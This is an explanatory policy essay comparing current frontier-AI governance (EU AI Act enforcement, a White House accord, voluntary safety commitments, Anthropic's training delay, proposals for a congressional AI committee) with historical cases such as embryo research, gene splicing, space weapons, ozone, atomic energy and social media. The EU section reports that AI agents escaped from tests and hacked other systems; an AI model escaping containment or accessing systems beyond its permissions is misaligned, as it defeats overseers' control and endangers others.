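The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the bill. It became law in 2024. The rules for those models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

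The Act now goes further than any American law on frontier AI. The CSIS comparison found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The state laws define a catastrophe by numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU's rules, and companies that sign it must send their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

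The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. That is far more than California's fine of $1 million per violation, and more likely to deter a large developer.

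The first test may come soon. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents because it exempts research. If they are right, a model could do damage during testing without its developer breaking the rules written for the model's release.

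So far each step has led to the next, up to the point of enforcement. The approaching deadline seems to have led companies to write fuller frameworks, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will make companies follow them.

### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September 2026 took much less time. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

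The accord does not depend on a bill passing or an agency enforcing it. It came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning and includes a request for outside auditors, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53. If all six companies meet the December deadline, officials will have obtained in three months something state legislatures argued about for years.

However, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready, and they will choose and pay those auditors themselves. It will be easy to check in January whether each company has an auditor, but harder to find out whether that auditor can see unreleased models, publish criticism or delay a launch. A company could legally fire its auditor in March, although doing so would break its promise.

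### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The accord has a precedent. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as testing and security. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have protected their weights well without saying how, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct.

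The promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks is simpler to check, because it only requires seeing whether a framework exists. CSIS counts 20 companies that signed, and Zhu found 12 developers that had published a framework. By that measure, 60% kept the commitment, even though there was no penalty for breaking it.

Zhu then traced 710 commitments in these documents from one version to the next. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% by a more lenient standard. They were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what it changed.

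These figures warrant some caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human who reviewed its work. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as a weakening. Weakening a promise is also different from breaking it, since a company might delete a sentence and keep running the same test. Still, the results suggest that relying on a voluntary commitment for several years is risky, because the company may rewrite it in that time.

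### Conduct that changed without a legal duty

Developers sometimes do more than any law or accord calls for. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The company acted first, and its decision drew officials' attention. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring a government review before the most capable models were released, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. By then five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release.

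The government could also act without a new law. On 12 June it used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. But the officials who made that decision could reverse it just as quickly. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation with a fixed procedure. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

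Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

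Nobody required this, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Political pressure may have played a part, since the announcement came two months after the accord and four weeks after the midterms. But Amodei had been calling for guardrails for some time, and Anthropic might have done the same if Congress had ignored the subject.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors can still train their own models. A law that made every frontier developer wait could postpone these capabilities longer, but it would have to get through the stages that stopped SB 1047 and Colorado's first act.

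The estimate covers only timing. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date, six weeks of security work could still prevent theft of the model, and better alignment could make the model less likely to misbehave. Outsiders will find it hard to judge these benefits until Anthropic has trained the model and let someone else test it.

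## Space, embryo research, gene splicing and the ozone layer: political engagement that set lasting rules

Laws on AI are too new for anyone to know whether they will last, but older technologies have longer records. Verity Harding bases much of her hope for AI on three of them. This section compares Britain's limit on embryo research, the American rules on gene splicing, the treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit and the agreement to protect the ozone layer. In all four cases, politicians took up a technical subject, and a rule followed that lasted for decades. The cases differ a lot in who took part and how much the politics mattered.

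### The Warnock committee

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, produced its first baby in Britain in July 1978. IVF also gave scientists living human embryos to study, and no British law limited what they could do with them. In July 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards.

The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists 16 members. Six were doctors, and another, Anne McLaren, ran a research unit on the development of mammals. The other nine included two social workers, a part-time judge, a theologian and the vice-president of an advice service for immigrants. The group was mixed but not a cross-section of the public, since ministers chose the members and most held senior posts. The committee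 also took evidence from many organisations, though it regretted hearing from fewer minority and special interest groups than it wanted.

Members thought people might find an experiment unacceptable however useful it was, so they did not think adding up benefits and harms could settle the question. But they noticed that people with very different beliefs all wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed". They thought the question of when life begins mixed facts with moral judgements, so they declined to answer it and asked how people ought to treat an embryo. Most concluded that it deserved some legal protection but not the status of a child, so scientists could do research under licence and for a limited time. Three members opposed the research altogether.

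Because an embryo develops continuously, biology alone did not determine the limit. The British Medical Association suggested 14 days after fertilisation. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17, when the nervous system starts to form. Others argued that only pain mattered, which implied a limit of about 22 days, minus a few for safety. The committee chose 14 days, just before the "primitive streak", the first visible feature of the future body, usually appears. This is also about the last point when an embryo can split into identical twins. The committee admitted that it needed a precise number partly to calm public anxiety.

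Under Warnock's proposals, keeping an embryo alive for more than 14 days would be a crime. She later told an interviewer, whom BioEdge quotes, that the proposals got through Parliament only because they set a definite number of days. The later debate gives her claim some support, though she may have overrated her own idea. According to Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate* (1997), a review of a book by the sociologist Michael Mulkay, all sides agreed that nobody should experiment on embryos after 14 days and argued only about experiments before then.

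### The attempted ban of 1985

When Parliament first discussed the report, in the autumn of 1984, most of the peers and MPs who spoke firmly opposed embryo research. Hansard (1984) records one of several petitions, in which 258 people from in and around Margate welcomed the committee's statement that the embryo's status was a matter of fundamental principle.

That December, Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. But it was a private member's bill, without a guaranteed place in the timetable, and in June it failed to get the extra time it needed.

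*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes the campaign that scientists began in response. Three Cambridge University researchers, whose five-year programme would have largely stopped under a ban, wrote to MPs and newspapers. They joined forces with the Birth Control Campaign, which already knew how Parliament worked. By November 1985 the campaigners had a formal organisation, Progress, and the support of disability charities such as MENCAP. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College had meanwhile set up a voluntary licensing authority, so the research had oversight five years before the law required it.

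The campaigners' best argument was that research would let doctors test an embryo for a genetic disorder before placing it in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. The argument also divided the other side, because Powell approved of such testing and some of his allies did not.

Powell and his allies demanded evidence that scientists were really working on this. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this demand spurred the research, since serious work on testing human embryos began only in 1986. A team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancies five days before the Commons voted again in 1990. If they are right, the political argument helped to create the technology that then helped to win the vote. Johnson was one of the three Cambridge researchers, though, so this is partly an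 insider's account. A new method of copying DNA was also becoming available at about that time, which could also explain scientists' interest, but they make a fair case that the interest came first.

### Whether argument changed MPs' minds

The government finally introduced its own bill, with two alternative clauses, one allowing embryo research and one banning it. The government took no side and gave members a free vote. The Lords chose the clause allowing research, and on 23 April 1990 MPs voted on an amendment that would have restored the ban.

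| Vote in the Commons | For a ban | Against a ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's bill, February 1985 | 238 | 66 | 304 |
| Amendment to the government's bill, April 1990 | 193 | 364 | 557 |

MPs then approved the clause allowing research by 362 votes to 189, and the bill became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

Most of the swing could have come from MPs who had not voted in 1985, rather than from MPs who changed their minds. Support for a ban fell by only 45 votes, while opposition rose by 298, so at least 253 of the MPs who voted in 1990 had not voted the first time. Some of them had entered Parliament at the 1987 election. The 1985 vote was also on a Friday, when many MPs are in their constituencies, while the 1990 vote was on a Monday night in government time.

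According to Hansard, Alan Beith, Bernard Braine and Richard Tracey spoke against research in the 1985 debate and voted for a ban in 1990. Frank Dobson, Jo Richardson and Peter Thurnham took the opposite side both times. People who make speeches on a subject are the least likely to change their minds about it, so these six are weak evidence about other MPs. Comparing every MP's two votes would show how many switched sides.

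Procedure mattered at least as much as argument. Powell's bill had the support of 78% of those voting but failed for lack of time. According to the Times Higher Education review, the government delayed until opinion had shifted, which gave the scientists five years to make their case. They stayed united, while religious opinion was divided, and they popularised the word "pre-embryo" for an embryo of up to 14 days. According to Bigg's study of McLaren's part in the debates, the campaign built its case around that contested term and the promise of genetic testing. McLaren had moved from the committee to the campaign, so she was both an adviser to the government and an advocate.

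Most likely, parliamentary procedure saved embryo research in 1985, and the campaign then won over MPs who had no settled view. That would fit Zelizer's American trials, in which briefings did little to move legislators who usually disagreed with a bill's sponsor. People can change their minds more when they study a question for longer. Warnock's committee wrote that every member's feelings had changed during two years of work, though three members still dissented.

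Britain might well have banned most embryo research in 1985 if there had been a little more parliamentary time. If Parliament had done nothing, scientists would probably have kept voluntarily to a limit of about 14 days. An American government report had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, and although it never became US law, scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. British politics added a criminal penalty and a licensing authority. Before that, as the health secretary Kenneth Clarke told MPs in 1990, researchers could legally have tried to create hybrids of humans and animals.

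The Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits the Warnock report's ethical foundations for the Act's survival for more than 35 years, but warns that new science is testing its boundaries. The 14-day limit was also easy to obey, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. Now that the limit prevents research that scientists could otherwise do, the regulator has recommended extending it to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports.

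### Gene splicing at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might make a dangerous microbe by accident, and they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the experiments, with precautions that depended on the risk of each. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American research, held a public meeting a year later and issued guidelines in June 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

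On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, telling the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. A second hearing followed in July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and for a board to review them.

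Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism. He chose local people instead, among them an infectious disease doctor and a nurse who was also a social worker. They had to decide whether the research could harm public health in the city.

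In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under extra safeguards, and the council adopted its proposals the next month. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, to proceed with care. But they had also considered whether the work should happen in their city at all, which the scientists had largely taken as settled. The ordinance also bound everyone in Cambridge, including companies, while NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding money. The process delayed the work by about seven months. This is one case, in a city full of universities, but it is evidence against the fear that laypeople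 will reject what they don't understand. Danish consensus conferences later gave ordinary citizens a similar task at the national level.

Members of Congress also tried to regulate the research, as Cambridge had. In 1977 and 1978 they introduced several bills, including one from Senator Ted Kennedy for a national commission. Scientists lobbied against the bills, arguing that the research now looked less dangerous than they had feared, and none became law. The NIH guidelines nonetheless remained a condition of funding.

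Without the hearings, Harvard would probably have built its laboratory under the NIH guidelines, and the difference in safety might have been small. Cambridge Day says the debate led to the city's biotechnology boom. Clear rules may have reassured investors, but having Harvard and MIT nearby is at least as good an explanation.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It also bans military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty does not prohibit launching a nuclear missile through space toward a target, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons in orbit.

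Few people had a say in the Outer Space Treaty. The talks took place in a United Nations committee, but The Space Review describes them as largely between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its own draft. The US Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in April 1967, three months after it opened for signature.

One view is that the two powers gave up very little. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* says the treaty closed off "unattractive avenues for military competition" while leaving both sides free to use satellites for early warning and checking on arms control. A ground-based missile could already reach the other side in about half an hour, so a bomb in orbit would have added little.

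*A Celestial Magna Carta*, a history of the ban, suggests that the ban was harder to achieve. In the decade after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, its supporters had to overcome the US Air Force's strong ambitions for weapons in space. Both accounts can be true, because a weapon that adds little to a country's security can still matter a great deal to the military service that wants to operate it. The US and the Soviet Union had already declared in 1963 that they would not station such weapons in orbit, so they might have refrained without a treaty. But a binding treaty gave the Air Force less chance to reopen the question after the next Soviet success.

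### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Congress opened hearings that year, according to Dialogue Earth, although the threat was still mostly a prediction.

Some companies and states acted against CFCs before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon banned them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the chemists' hypothesis but advised the government to wait. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the following month anyway, and in March 1978 they banned CFCs as propellants in most sprays.

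By then, emissions from sprays had already fallen by 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Manufacturers could switch to other gases or to a simple pump. Some were probably responding to customers and some to the prospect of a ban, but the totals don't show how much of the fall came from each.

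Dialogue Earth argues that governments acted on ozone with little public pressure. It notes that The New York Times ran about 20 stories on the subject in 1982, which was more than the combined total of ten leading newspapers in any other year of the period. The argument may be right about the 1980s, but it seems too strong for the earlier fight over spray cans, when campaigners were calling for a boycott.

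Refrigerators were harder because nobody had a good substitute ready. *Du Pont*, a critical account from Greenpeace, claims that DuPont, the leading producer, suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president because it expected no immediate regulation. *Du Pont* also quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that it saw "no immediate crisis" that called for the US to regulate alone. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and governments were negotiating.

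In September 1987 the US and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* mentions a recent letter to the company from three senators and a Senate hearing due the following week. A scientific panel had also just reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, so the decision can't be credited to the senators alone.

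Falkner (2005) thinks that histories of the Montreal Protocol give too much weight to governments and too little to companies, whose decisions about technology shape what negotiators can agree on. Maxwell (1997), writing about DuPont, also doubts the usual lessons drawn from Montreal. A producer with a substitute to sell has good reason to want a rule that stops its competitors from selling the old product. That would make DuPont one of Yandle's bootleggers, though the ozone layer still benefited from the rule.

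Without political pressure, spray cans would probably have changed more slowly, and refrigerators much more slowly. If Greenpeace is right about why DuPont stopped its research, the company looked for substitutes when it expected rules and gave up when it didn't. That would be the clearest evidence in the four cases that politics changed a company's behavior, though Greenpeace was one of DuPont's opponents.

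### Conditions behind the lasting rules

| | Embryo research | Gene splicing | Weapons in orbit | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 14 days | A containment level for each kind of experiment | No weapons of mass destruction | Half of 1986 levels by 1998 |
| Who had to obey | Specialist clinics and laboratories | Mainly laboratories with federal grants | At first, two powers | A small number of chemical companies |
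| What they could do instead | Study younger embryos | Use safer laboratories | Keep missiles on the ground | Switch to substitutes |
| Who applied the rule | A licensing authority | NIH and, in Cambridge, the city | Each power watched the other | National agencies |

All four rules were fairly definite, so people could check whether they were followed, and all left the people bound by them an acceptable alternative. A trusted regulator helped with embryo research, but the space treaty has lasted without one. Agreement was easier when few parties had to be bound. The comparison with AI is weakest on this last point, as the Morning Star's objection about the two space powers suggests.

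Political pressure can help to produce a safer alternative that does not yet exist. Powell's challenge seems to have hastened the genetic testing of embryos, and the prospect of regulation seems to have revived the search for CFC substitutes. Politicians who wait until a safer technology is cheap may therefore wait longer than they need to.

These cases give only partial support for including the public. Harding sees scientists and politicians working with the public in her examples, but ordinary residents had a formal part in the decision only in Cambridge. Elsewhere they signed petitions, answered polls or stopped buying aerosol sprays, while professionals, diplomats and companies worked out the terms. All four cases are successes, so they can't show how often lawmakers had the same advantages and still failed.

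## Atomic energy, the internet and social media: attention that was captured, late or without result

Politicians have also spent years on a technology, only for the rules to favour its promoters, come late or never pass. Atomic energy has the closest parallels with AI. Some of the people who built the first atomic bombs warned of the danger, and a senator now wants to copy for AI the committee that Congress created to oversee atomic energy.

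### The scientists' movement of 1945–46

On 3 October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill on atomic energy that the War Department had drafted. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which includes a history of the period, says the bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission closely tied to the military, whose members the president would have had little power to dismiss. President Truman backed the plan, and the House Military Affairs Committee at first held only one day of hearings on it.

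Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to the May–Johnson bill. They didn't want military officers running their research, and they feared prison sentences for breaking broad secrecy rules. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, went to Washington with colleagues and testified when the committee reopened its hearings. That autumn, groups from the wartime laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its members explained nuclear physics to senators and journalists and won support from churches, unions and civic groups. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, however, supported the bill at first.

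Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wrote the alternative. He chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its scientific adviser. After several weeks of hearings, he introduced a bill for a civilian commission whose members the president could dismiss. The House passed it by 256 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The scientists won civilian control but got much less openness than they wanted. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators became more worried about security. They added a military liaison committee to the bill and changed a section heading from "dissemination of information" to "control of information". The final law was so strict that the United States stopped sharing most atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

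It is hard to say how much of the victory was due to the scientists. According to the Congressional Research Service, the May–Johnson bill slowed down when the White House realised how much authority the president would lose. Some senators had also objected, the day after the bill was introduced, that sending it to the Military Affairs Committee would suggest atomic energy was only for war. The bill therefore faced some resistance before the scientists had organised. They probably contributed most by making a civilian alternative workable and popular by the time Truman needed one.

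They failed in their larger aim, which was to prevent a nuclear arms race. A State Department report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed an international authority to control uranium and all dangerous atomic work. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The US wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

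The scientists could reach American senators, but they had no comparable way to influence Stalin. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence face a similar problem. Persuading a majority in Congress or Parliament would be a large achievement, but it would not bind governments those lawmakers can't influence.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

McMahon's law also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from one party. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, which could send its own version to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation. When the House and Senate passed different versions, committee members also negotiated the final text. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the yearly bills for the Atomic Energy Commission,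 the new civilian agency, needed such negotiations.

The agency had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters. Other members of Congress knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The committee also employed about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten.

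Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, two scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. They wrote in 1961 that without it the country would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy. This is unusually strong testimony that legislators' engagement can change an outcome, although the Cold War also gave the US reasons to build weapons.

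The committee used its power mostly to expand the technology. From 1949 it urged more action from an agency that Green and Rosenthal described as "willing but cautious", and from 1955 it pushed for faster development of civilian reactors. Observers also credit it with a part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon, who had championed civilian control, became a leading advocate of a larger nuclear arsenal. In 1957 Congress passed a law, named after committee members Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, that limited what companies would have to pay after a reactor accident.

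Stigler's theory of capture fits this history only partly. In 1946 there was no private nuclear power industry to capture a regulator, because the government owned the reactors and the fuel. The committee's members believed in atomic energy and helped to create the industry that later benefited from their support. Officials with a programme to protect also had influence. When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by how much sway Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had over it.

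Secrecy made the problem worse. Few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge the committee, and it usually presented them with one finished bill. The committee settled many important questions in negotiations with the agency, so there was little public debate where critics could raise reactor safety or nuclear waste.

### How critics found other committees and courts

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) used civilian nuclear power to study how a "policy monopoly" breaks down. They argue that a small group of institutions can make policy that strongly favours an industry, but that people who lose out can appeal to other institutions. Whether they get a hearing depends partly on how the public sees the issue. When the public associated atomic power with cheap, modern electricity, other committees had little reason to seek authority over it. As critics drew attention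 to radiation, accidents and waste, it became a concern for anyone responsible for health or the environment.

Courts were one of these other routes. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission had to take environmental harm seriously before licensing a reactor. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate body. That year the House also told its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programmes, including waste disposal.

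By then some of the joint committee's members had doubts. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in August 1977, 31 years after creating it.

Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, but the critics were not the only cause. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and reactors were running far over budget. It is unclear whether building fewer reactors reduced harm, since coal plants supplied some of the electricity instead and their pollution also kills people. Baumgartner and Jones's explanation of why policy changed so quickly doesn't establish whether the change was wise.

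By this account, opponents of nuclear power took their case to other committees and the courts. Critics of a powerful AI committee could similarly take theirs to state legislatures. Federal preemption of state AI laws, which is in dispute, would remove that option.

### Proposals to copy the joint committee for AI

On 6 December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the one from 1946. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She sees nuclear power as an example of the country taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it" (quoted in Newsweek). Slotkin (2026) says the committee would have "full power to pass laws" and oversee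 the industry. Only the two chambers can pass a law, but the 1946 committee could write bills and put them before both.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, supports a related idea in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It considers automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, a danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A select committee usually has a limited task and lifetime, whereas the atomic committee was permanent. Senate Democrats haven't settled on a method, and the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a rival proposal for a select committee.

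Congress has good reasons to copy the atomic committee. AI bills now fall to many committees, each with a few members who understand the subject. A joint committee could hire a technical staff, review confidential test results and agree on one bill for both chambers. If the law required developers to keep it "fully and currently informed", its members would not have to wait for a leak or an accident to learn that AI agents had escaped from a test.

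The atomic committee's power would be hard to reproduce, however. It used a legislative veto, which let Congress block some of the agency's decisions without passing a law. The Supreme Court declared such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. The committee also relied on other members' lack of interest, whereas many members of Congress are interested in AI. It never faced a Congress in which different parties controlled the two chambers, so nobody knows how well it would have worked then.

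The biggest difference between atomic energy and AI is who holds the information. In 1946 a government agency had nearly all of it, and Congress could order that agency to share it. Private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. A joint committee would need subpoenas or a new reporting law to get it, and staff who could notice what a company had left out.

Others have proposed copying the committee before. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a note the agency released in 2005, records that Senator Mike Mansfield twice urged it as the model for overseeing intelligence. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of 2001, suggested the same in 2004. The Senate left the idea out of its reforms that October, but the Congressional Research Service (2008) still described the atomic committee as "often cited as a model". The House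 and Senate intelligence committees already had the right, in the same words as the 1946 law, to be kept "fully and currently informed". The 9/11 Commission nonetheless judged their oversight "dysfunctional", so a right to information is not enough for effective oversight.

The atomic committee did the opposite of pausing, which should worry Slotkin in particular. An AI committee might start with members who want strict limits and end up defending American developers against China, especially if its members served for decades and got most of their information from those developers. Congress could reduce this risk with fixed terms for members, public hearings with non-industry witnesses, and a date on which the committee expires unless both chambers renew it. It could also leave the promotion of AI to other committees. These measures would weaken the committee somewhat, since its predecessor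 drew some of its strength from long service and secrecy.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government. The paper draws on different precedents, from the end of the Cold War and the aftermath of 9/11. A commission is less likely to become a permanent ally of the industry, because it disbands after writing its report. But it can't enact its own proposals. For example, the Senate ignored the 9/11 Commission's advice about a joint committee.

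### The internet's light rules and the turn to surveillance

The US government paid for much of the early internet and opened it to business in the 1990s with deliberately few rules. Section 230 of a 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997, the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing minors indecent material online that same year.

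Lawmakers and officials looked at the internet and chose to do little. Supporters of permissionless innovation consider this their best example, since American internet companies went on to dominate much of the world. It is a strong argument against requiring a licence to open a website, but a weaker one against privacy law, because nobody knows whether a modest law on personal data would have held those companies back.

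In 1998 the government also had to decide who would manage domain names, such as those ending in ".com". The computer scientist Jon Postel had overseen much of the system. Some people wanted an international body to take it over, but the Commerce Department chose a new private non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The US kept a supervisory role until 2016.

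ICANN also tried to involve the public. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted, a tiny share of users, and critics doubted that they represented the rest. ICANN abolished the elections two years later. It still runs the naming system, which has kept working as the number of users has grown into the billions. But everyone online benefits from a single directory of names, which gives companies and governments a reason to cooperate. They may lack such a reason when a safety rule slows one of them down.

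Privacy law shows how an unrelated event can push an issue off the agenda. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law on online privacy. After the attacks of September 2001, lawmakers wanted security agencies to collect more information. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks. A privacy law might have failed anyway, since the FTC's new chairman thought it was too early for one.

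The companies' growing stores of personal data then became useful to the government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data it was obtaining from internet and telephone companies. That July the House voted 217 to 205 against stopping the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later, Snowden's disclosures led Congress to end that programme by law, but much of the other surveillance he had exposed continued.

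### Social media hearings and child-safety bills

Congress began its best-known hearings on social media in April 2018, when Facebook already had more than two billion users. Mark Zuckerberg testified for two days after reports that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of up to 87 million people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave senators internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In January 2024 senators questioned five chief executives, and Zuckerberg apologised to bereaved parents at the hearing.

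In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders. Hearings, a whistleblower and grieving families had drawn attention to the issue, but House leaders never brought the bill to a vote. Some opponents feared that platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves, and companies lobbied against it. Senators reintroduced the bill in May 2025. In December 2025 a House subcommittee approved a weaker version without the reasonable care requirement.

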